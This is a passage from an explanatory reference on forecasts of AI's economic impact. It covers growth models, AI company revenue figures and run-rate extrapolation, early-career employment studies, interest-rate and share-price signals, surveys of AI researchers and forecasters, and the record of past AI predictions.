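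| Erdil and Besiroglu | An AI worker costs $15,000, can do any job, and the economy invests 20% of output | Growth exceeds 30% a year |

The models derive the last column from the middle one, which is where most of the disagreement lies. Jones and Tonetti's model has the firmest historical basis, with official data on output, productivity and the income of workers and machines. But they chose the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year, by what they call introspection. They also picked the share of tasks that machines can never do, 3% in one case, to illustrate a possibility. Erdil and Besiroglu derive fast growth from full automation, but their equations can't show that it will happen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) therefore treats Erdil and Besiroglu's review and Davidson's report as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

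Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model in which investment in computing and better algorithms leads to automation, and automation leads to growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE produces surges in growth more easily than they expected. But users of the model have to assume how much computing it takes to automate the whole economy, and that number can't be estimated from economic data.

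AI Frontiers suggests observations that could help test the assumptions. If copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses and electricians hold up, AI is probably still confined to Acemoglu's easy tasks. If patents per research dollar start to rise, AI may be speeding up innovation. The most useful number would be an updated estimate of the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, which Jones and Tonetti put at 1.7%. A sustained rise to 4% would match their faster case, and explosive growth within about a decade would need a rate closer to 20%.

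## What the economy and financial markets show so far

Economists can't use growth models to work out how quickly firms will adopt AI or which workers they will stop hiring, so they look for early signs in company accounts, payroll records and market prices. So far, sales of AI have risen sharply and young people's job prospects have worsened in some office occupations, but nobody has found a clear effect on GDP.

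### Sales, customers and investment

Anthropic's accounts are the best public record of AI sales, because the company had to disclose them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), except the early 2026 figure, which comes from Fortune (2026).

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
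|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | – |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Headlines usually quote a different number, called annualised revenue or the run rate. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, gives Anthropic's formula:

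run rate = 13 × usage fees over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, roughly 14% more than a month earlier. Most of the company's revenue comes from metered use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The run rate can therefore rise sharply after one busy month, and fall just as fast if customers cut their spending.

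OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this difference is why some reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion.

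By Anthropic's method, the two companies together sell about $150 billion of AI a year, or 0.14% of a world economy of roughly $110 trillion. Even that share overstates the direct effect on GDP, because when a law firm pays for AI, statisticians add the payment to the AI company's output but subtract it from the law firm's contribution. GDP rises only if the law firm produces more, or if the people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

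Adoption is harder to measure than sales. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months, and about 250 now pay at least $10 million. But these figures don't show how the customers' work has changed. Lee (2026), in *Position*, points out that much of the data on use is proprietary or badly logged, so researchers rely on surveys and on guesses about which occupations AI could affect.

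AI companies are spending as if demand will keep rising. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Some of the contracts require payment even if the company doesn't use the capacity. Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not they prove useful, although imported chips don't count towards GDP. So a rise in GDP during a building boom is poor evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

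### Can revenue be extrapolated?

In the spring of 2026, forecasters and sceptics argued online about what these sales imply. The forecasters considered revenue better evidence than test scores or comparisons with the brain because interpreting it takes so little theory. They reasoned that people who pay for a tool and use it every day probably know whether it helps, even if investors may get carried away. If sales keep growing at roughly the recent pace, AI will be a large part of the economy within a decade.

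One participant estimated how much AI revenue would indicate AGI. If the world's knowledge work is worth $35 trillion a year, and each dollar spent on AI produces six dollars of value, then about $6 trillion of annual AI revenue would mean AI was producing as much value as all knowledge work. The participant thought that even $1 trillion to $3 trillion, if still growing strongly, would be fairly strong evidence of AGI. An AI estimated both inputs, so the thresholds are very rough.

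The leading sceptic answered that any fast-growing firm would eventually outgrow the world economy if its trend continued. Anthropic's run rate rose 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Two more such periods would take it to $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, or 24 times the present world economy. The sceptic gave the example of a sandwich chain whose sales grow by about 15% a year, and calculated that they would exceed America's GDP within 30 years. It would actually take about 60 years, but the argument still holds. The trend has to break at some point, and past sales can't be used to predict whether that will happen before or after someone builds AGI.

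The sandwich shops do differ from Anthropic in how long the trend has to continue. Anthropic's sales would pass $1 trillion about two years after reaching $30 billion if they kept growing at their three-year pace, so the forecasters needed the trend to last for less time than it already had.

Later figures partly support both sides. The three-year trend implied that Anthropic's run rate would be about $89 billion at the end of October, close to the actual $81 billion. But much of that growth came early in the year. Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's announcements, which put the run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, more than a fivefold rise in five months. Since May, it has grown at a rate of only about threefold a year.

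The sceptic had offered to bet that Anthropic's run rate would stay below $125 billion at the end of 2026 and below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. If it keeps growing by 14% a month, it will reach about $105 billion by the first date and just over $200 billion by the second, so the sceptic would win the first bet and narrowly lose the second. Anthropic warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply. But the sceptic had also cited a leaked company projection of about $150 billion in 2029, and the run rate was already more than half that in October 2026.

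OpenAI's revenue clearly broke from its trend when it plateaued, after growing by 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Insiders blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and customers who had stopped spending more. Since Anthropic added about $10 billion to its run rate in October, the plateau looks more like lost ground to competitors than a fall in demand for AI. The industry's total revenue is therefore a better basis for extrapolation. If OpenAI's revenue was flat in October, the two companies' combined run rate, calculated by Anthropic's method, grew by about 7% that month, from $141 billion to $151 billion, or 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion in about 2.3 years and $6 trillion in about four and a half.

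An accurate revenue forecast would not settle the question of AGI. Narrow products can earn a lot, as search advertising does. Competition could also keep revenue low if AI became very capable but cheap. Price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter. AI sales are strong evidence that the technology is useful and that firms can adopt it quickly, but much weaker evidence about how general it is. If revenue reached several trillion dollars, though, it would be hard to believe that narrow products alone explained it.

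### Young workers and missing jobs

The best-known sign of an effect on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who studied American payroll records. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. An occupation is "exposed" if a language model could do many of its tasks, whether or not any employer uses one. Older workers in the most exposed occupations fared better, as *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) notes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives the decline for young workers as 16%.

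Comparing age groups helps rule out some other explanations, such as a collapse in demand for software, which should have hurt older programmers too. But an ordinary slump also hits young workers first, because struggling firms usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off.

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared young workers' recent decline in jobs exposed to generative AI with declines around earlier recessions. They measured how far the youngest workers had fallen behind older ones in exposed jobs, then subtracted the same gap in less exposed jobs. In one set of American administrative data, they found a relative decline of about 16%. Similar declines had occurred during and after earlier recessions, without generative AI. Meng and Chen conclude that young people probably do have less access to exposed jobs, but that these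 data can't show whether AI is the reason.

The timing is also disputed. According to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found began partly before generative AI and shrinks after adjusting for education. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of a similar decline to monetary policy. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues later reported that, after adjusting for differences between firms, the decline becomes statistically detectable only in 2024. They also found no sign that exposed occupations are unusually sensitive to interest rates.

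Humlum and Vestergaard could link Danish jobs to employers' use of AI, using data the American payroll study lacked. They found a similar decline among young workers, but it wasn't concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. This is the strongest evidence against AI adoption as the cause of the decline, at least in Denmark. It doesn't rule out every effect, since staff may use AI without encouragement and employers may delay hiring because they expect AI to improve. Firms also don't adopt AI at random. Lee observes that a labour shortage can lead a firm to invest in AI, so the adopters may be firms that would otherwise have been hiring more than their rivals.

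Gimbel and colleagues examined the whole American workforce and found that the mix of occupations had remained broadly stable. This is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but it can't rule out a real decline among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations make up 2% of the workforce. If their employment fell by 13%, only about 0.26% of all jobs would be lost, which is easy to miss in national totals.

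A larger estimate appeared in November 2026, when the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people firms never hired, which fits the evidence on young workers.

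This method can't separate AI from anything else that changed after the pandemic, and the report lists AI only as a possible cause. The result also depends on the projected trend. If there are about 70 million white-collar jobs, overestimating their growth by 0.3 percentage points a year would create a gap of 1.5 million in seven years. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a projection.

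These studies make it likely that office work has become harder to enter, and AI is a plausible partial cause. The results fit both a coming transformation and an ordinary technology that changes who gets hired. AI could even help beginners. In a large study of customer support, also cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, an AI assistant raised novices' productivity much more than that of experienced staff. Employers might respond by hiring fewer juniors or by giving the same number more to do.

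### Why GDP may respond late

In March 2026, Karger and colleagues judged that any effect of AI on the whole economy was still hard to tell apart from normal fluctuations. Past technologies suggest that the effects of even a very important invention are hard to detect in its early years.

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. These changes required new buildings and managers who knew how to use them.

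Official statistics can miss such preparation. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm of 100 people that produces $10 million a year might assign ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. If output fell to $9 million, measured productivity would fall by 10%, because statisticians don't count the new way of working as output. If all 100 people produced $13 million the following year, measured productivity would rise by 44%, although the firm would be producing only 30% more than at the start.

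*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread as fast as people, organisations and laws change. It also warns against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The tools have improved enormously since then, so these figures are out of date, but hours of use are still a better measure.

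AI may spread faster than electricity did, because customers can buy it over the internet and businesses would have to reorganise less around a system that could learn a job as a new employee does. But anyone who cites electricity's 40-year delay to explain why AI hasn't moved GDP, and also forecasts a transformation within five years, needs to explain why AI's delay will be shorter.

### When a missing effect would start to count

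The size of the predicted effect determines how soon economists should be able to see it. Suppose productivity growth varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year for unrelated reasons. An increase stands out once it is twice the uncertainty in the average, which takes roughly this long:

years of data = (2 × 1.5 / increase in growth)²

| Prediction | Increase in annual growth | Years needed to notice it |
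|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | About 1,800 |
| OECD, low estimate | 0.4 points | 56 |
| OECD, high estimate | 1.3 points | 5 |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster case | 2.2 points at the start | 2 |
| Explosive growth | 27 points | Under 1 |

The OECD figures, which Karger and colleagues cite, apply to countries where AI can affect a lot of work. Testing the forecasts against real data would take longer than the table suggests, because growth might rise gradually and statisticians revise their figures. Even so, normal growth in 2026 is already some evidence against Jones and Tonetti's faster case, in which growth reaches 6.1% by 2030, but it is almost no evidence for or against Acemoglu's forecast.

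For forecasts of explosive growth, the delay should be counted from the date when AI can do whole jobs for less than a worker's wage. Epoch AI's tests in November 2026 suggest that AI can't yet do this even at one small research organisation. Both an enthusiast and a sceptic would therefore have expected normal growth this year, so seeing it gives them little reason to change their minds.

If AI had been doing most office jobs cheaply for three years and growth was still 2%, that would be evidence against a transformation. If this outcome had a 20% chance when a transformation is on its way and an 80% chance when it isn't, the likelihood ratio would be one quarter. Someone who had given a 70% chance to transformation following human-level AI should then cut it to about 37%. Anyone who thinks 20% is too low should say so in advance and name the year by which growth ought to have risen.

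### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have money at stake in the long-run future, so market prices might register a transformation before GDP does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish developed this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and both push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. The same is true of people who expect AI to kill everyone, since savings would be useless to them. Leaving out the risk of death, the standard formula is:

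real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

Here θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that long-term real rates have tended to be higher in countries with higher growth forecasts.

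No government pays anything like 31%, so investors clearly aren't sure that explosive growth is coming. They could still think it quite possible. If growth exploded, people would be so rich by the time a 30-year bond matured that the repayment would mean almost nothing to them. A buyer who gives this a probability p will therefore pay about 1 − p times the normal price for a bond that pays out only at the end. Spread over T years, the extra yield is:

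extra yield = −ln(1 − p) / T

The sceptic's 6% chance from the earlier example would raise the yield on a 30-year bond by only 0.2 percentage points, and the enthusiast's 42% would raise it by 1.8 points. The larger rise would be noticeable if nothing else affected interest rates, but many other things do.

In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2.5%, less than the roughly 3.5% to 4% they offered when the government first sold them around 2000, so there was no obvious sign that expectations about AI had raised yields. But the yield had been below zero in 2021. Central banks' fight against inflation and heavy government borrowing are simpler explanations for the rise since then, though AI could account for some of it. Borrowing to build data centres can also raise rates, even if the investment later disappoints.

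### What share prices can reveal

It might seem that share prices should soar if investors expected explosive growth, but theory doesn't say so. Faster growth raises future profits, while higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. In the simplest model, where profits grow as fast as consumption:

share price / yearly profit = 1 / (impatience + (θ − 1) × growth)

Faster growth has no effect on the ratio when θ is 1 and lowers it when θ is above 1. Shares in AI companies could still rise while the rest of the market fell, unless competition or taxes took away the companies' profits.

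Investors can justify Anthropic's share price without expecting AI to transform the economy. The company went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and by 4 December its shares were trading 45% higher, which implies a valuation of about $2.2 trillion. If investors want a return of 10% a year and expect the company to be worth 25 times its annual profits in five years, it would then need profits of about $140 billion. At a 30% profit margin, that would take revenue of about $470 billion. This would make it one of the largest companies in the world, but its revenue would still be less than 0.5% of today's world output. The same price could also reflect a small chance of a far bigger outcome.

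Prices also react strongly to short-term news. The day after reports of OpenAI's flat revenue, shares in the data-centre company CoreWeave fell by 12% and Nvidia's fell by 8%, although Nvidia was also dealing with the aftermath of its chief executive's Senate hearing. Two months of weak sales at one company matter a lot to firms that have borrowed to build data centres now, but they provide little evidence about what the world will be like in 2040.

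Markets may be slow to price in a transformation even if some investors see it coming. A fund manager who bets against long-term bonds may have to wait 15 years to be proved right, and clients will probably leave before then. The winnings would also come only once everyone was rich, if they came at all. Investors can overlook much nearer dangers too. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China had locked down Wuhan. Still, people who are confident of explosive growth could act on that belief without convincing the market, by borrowing at today's rates and spending the money now. Interest rates give little sign that many people are doing so, which is evidence against the forecast.

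## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Surveys measure people's expectations of AI directly, whereas market prices also depend on many other things. AI researchers have typically put human-level AI around the middle of the century or later, and economists expect American growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI advances very quickly. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the largest survey with published dates, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the forecast by 69 years.

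### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and in every occupation by 2116.

The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and the date for occupations was 48 years earlier (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which gave researchers a good reason to change their minds, but forecasts that move this much in a year are not firmly based.

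*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' paper on the 2024 survey, sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Their answers are about two years old and predate AI's major mathematical proofs of 2026.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked about each milestone in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that the milestone had arrived to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers from 2023.

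| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

People asked to name a date for "every task" typically gave an even chance within 20 years, or by 2043, while those asked for a probability reached 50% only for the 40-year period, ending in 2063. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the wording must account for most of the difference.

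The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger, and it appears in the raw answers, which put a 50% chance at 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. Thinking about specific jobs first may have made full automation seem harder to respondents. Adamczewski found that others report the date for tasks far more often, so the public mostly hears the earlier date.

Wording can affect estimates of small probabilities even more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of human extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. AI Impacts knows of only one observation of this effect, but it is still a reason for caution about any survey answer of a few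 per cent.

### How thousands of answers become one date

The date 2047 is not the median of the dates that respondents named. AI Impacts calculated it in three steps:

1. It fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, giving a probability for every year.
2. For each year, it averaged the probabilities across all respondents.
3. It found the year in which the average reached 50%.

The curve used in step 1 can match only two of a respondent's three answers exactly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski found that such errors make little difference to the overall result, but that the averaging in step 2 matters a lot.

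If two people give a milestone a 1% chance by 2040 and a third gives it 90%, the average is 31% but the median is 1%. When asked about the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave answers near zero and many others gave answers near 100%, so an average of 50% describes hardly anyone. The average also rises very slowly as the forecast date gets later. For occupations, it reaches 20% in 2051 but 80% only in 2843.

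Averaging the years instead would be worse because a few respondents named extremely distant dates, which pushed the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation to about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski prefers to combine the tasks and occupations questions and take the median probability for each year. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average, so 2047 and 2073 are both reasonable summaries of the same data.

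A single date also doesn't show how much the researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%.

### What LEAP's panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys the same people every month, which makes it easier to see when they change their minds. It also draws on a broader group than the AI Impacts surveys. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

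In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer in both groups was 80%. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

People who quote "AGI by 2050" tend to leave out that the 50% chance by 2050 assumes AGI will happen at some point. Multiplying it by the 80% chance that AGI happens at all gives a 40% chance by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is about 2057. The same method gives about a 20% chance by 2039. These estimates are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people.

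LEAP's definition of AGI should be easier to meet than the AI Impacts definition, because it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. Yet LEAP's experts gave a later date. This may be partly because they had to predict when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it is built. LEAP also includes many people who don't build AI.

The institute also asked the experts to place AI in 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI's impact will be at least comparable to agriculture's by 2040, but the experts gave only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Some of them may expect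 AI to transform the world without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

The panel's forecasts became slightly bolder between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The institute also asked when AI will have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. At the rate METR had measured since 2023, that would happen by early 2027, so the experts were in effect predicting that the trend would slow sharply.

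### A percentage with the wrong label

The Forecasting Research Institute wrongly described one of LEAP's early results. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress.

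Suppose Ann is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate". Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, although Ann is sure that the majority won't choose "rapid". The institute later corrected its wording to describe the figure as a share of panelists. The experts' own probability of rapid progress may still have been close to 23%, but we can't calculate it from their answers.

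A follow-up post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, added that even the slow scenario contains disputed claims about household robots. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Someone who expected less progress by 2030 than the slow scenario describes still had to treat it as the closest match. Describing three levels of substantial progress may also have made such progress seem more likely.

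### What economists expect in each scenario

Karger and colleagues, whose survey is described at the start of this reference, used similar scenarios but asked people for their own probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The table shows part of each scenario for 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
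|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Autonomous laboratories quickly improve solar cells | Research that took years takes months or days |
| Software | AI handles half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | AI handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
| Robots | They can unload dishwashers in some homes | They wash dishes as quickly as people do | They do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people |
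| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The other groups gave similar answers. AI experts put the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress at 62%, economists at 61%, the public at 59% and superforecasters at 55%.

Each scenario assumes that different abilities advance together, but so far they haven't. In late 2026, AI's mathematical ability looked closest to the rapid scenario, while household robots were closer to the slow one. Karger and colleagues told people to choose the best overall match, so two people who both call a world "rapid" may disagree about whether its robots can work in a factory.

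The median economist expected American growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. The 3.5% is slightly below the roughly 4% that Karger and colleagues give for experts in general. The economy would reach $43.7 trillion in 2050 with growth of 2.5%, and $54.7 trillion, or 25% more, with growth of 3.5%. The economists also expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55%, and attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

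These changes would be large, but far short of explosive growth. In the rapid scenario, the economists thought there was an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7%. Even 7% is less than a quarter of the 30% that defines explosive growth, and below the roughly 10% that Jones and Tonetti's faster case reaches in 2040.

Karger and colleagues also asked respondents to explain their forecasts. Economists mentioned the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, work that still needs people, an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%.

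Most of these are good reasons to expect little change by 2030. They are weaker for 2050, because by then, in the rapid scenario, firms would have had 20 years to adopt robots that can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. An ageing population, for example, should matter much less once robots can do the work. The economists may have good answers to this, such as regulation or people's preference for human services, but the 3.5% figure alone is not a reason to reject a model that predicts faster growth.

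### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argues that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. If he is right, the debate should focus on measures of AI progress, such as time horizons and robot tests, because most people who agreed on those would also agree about growth.

Karger and colleagues tested this idea with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread of people's forecasts into parts with different causes. A person's overall growth forecast should equal the sum, over the three scenarios, of:

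probability of the scenario × growth expected in that scenario

Two people's overall growth forecasts can differ because they give the scenarios different probabilities or because they expect different growth in the same scenario. Suppose everyone expects growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 2.3% otherwise. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance then forecasts 2.42% overall, and someone who gives it a 50% chance forecasts 2.9%, about half a point more. Now suppose two people both give the rapid scenario a 30% chance and expect 2.3% growth otherwise, but one expects 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario and the other expects 10%. Their overall forecasts differ by almost two points.

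Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they expected different growth in the same scenario. They also found more disagreement within each group than between groups, so knowing that a forecaster is an economist or works at an AI company reveals little about their forecast.

Cunningham's view could still be partly right. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the long-run growth forecasts are for 2050. Two forecasters could agree that 2030 matches the rapid scenario, while one expects AI to improve enormously over the next 20 years and the other expects it to level off. The decomposition would count the gap between their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics, although they disagree about AI. A stricter test would also specify what AI and robots can do in 2050, what they cost and how many robots exist, and then ask forecasters to predict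 growth. If their forecasts still differed as much, that would be strong evidence against Cunningham's view.

### How much expert opinion is worth

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists, because people who expect a technology to fail rarely spend their careers on it. Surveys of economists may have their own bias, since economists know that countries already at the technological frontier have never grown by more than a few per cent a year for long.

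AI company staff may benefit when others believe in rapid progress, because that belief raises the value of their shares. The survey by Karger and colleagues shows little sign that this biases forecasts, as AI experts gave almost the same chance of moderate or rapid progress as economists did. But the AI experts included both company staff and policy researchers, so their combined result could hide a difference between the two groups.

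**Non-response.** Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If they gave an average 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 and the other 85% would have given 30%, the average for everyone contacted would be 33%. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested that, because news coverage of earlier surveys focused on AI's dangers, people who had seen it might be more likely to respond if they were worried.

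AI Impacts tried to prevent bias in who replied by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also compared the people who replied with those who didn't. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to take part as the average researcher, and those who did expected human-level AI sooner. Correcting for that would make the combined date earlier. These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule one out because the views of the 85% who didn't reply are unknown.

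The most serious problem with these surveys is that nobody has had the chance to learn how to predict human-level AI, because nobody has ever seen it arrive. This would be true even if everyone replied. Weather forecasters can learn from their mistakes because they find out the next day whether it rained. AI researchers know how models work but may know little about how factories adopt machines, and for economists it is often the other way round. Superforecasters have shown skill by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament in a given year or by being highly accurate on a public forecasting site, but mostly on short-range political and economic questions.

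AI Impacts itself says that researchers' forecasts vary so widely "that they must each be fairly inaccurate on average". Averaging many forecasts cancels out errors only if people make different ones. When errors are equally large and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the average of N opinions is only as accurate as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If the errors in 2,778 people's forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, averaging the forecasts is only about as accurate as averaging 3.3 independent ones. A correlation of that size is plausible because AI researchers read the same papers and use the same models. Surveying thousands more would hardly improve the accuracy of the average.

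Experts have seen the same test scores and trends as everyone else, so their forecasts are not independent of that evidence. A survey adds the most information when the experts know something the public doesn't, as staff at AI companies sometimes do.

The surveys show that experts take human-level AI seriously. The median LEAP expert gives it roughly a one in five chance by 2039, under a demanding definition. Surveyed economists, however, do not expect explosive growth even if AI becomes very capable. Where the groups disagree, their records on nearer-term questions are a better guide to whom to trust than their job titles. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress most, and AI experts less.

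## How earlier forecasts turned out

Sceptics often point out that several AI researchers promised human-level machines in the 1960s and were badly wrong. Since 2021, most forecasters have instead underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late depends on the period and on what people were trying to predict.

### Simon, Minsky and the 1960s

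The prediction that sceptics quote most comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts, dates it to 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980.

In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. That reading is generous, because people can keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Although the technology didn't advance as Simon predicted, his view of which jobs people would keep still looks reasonable.

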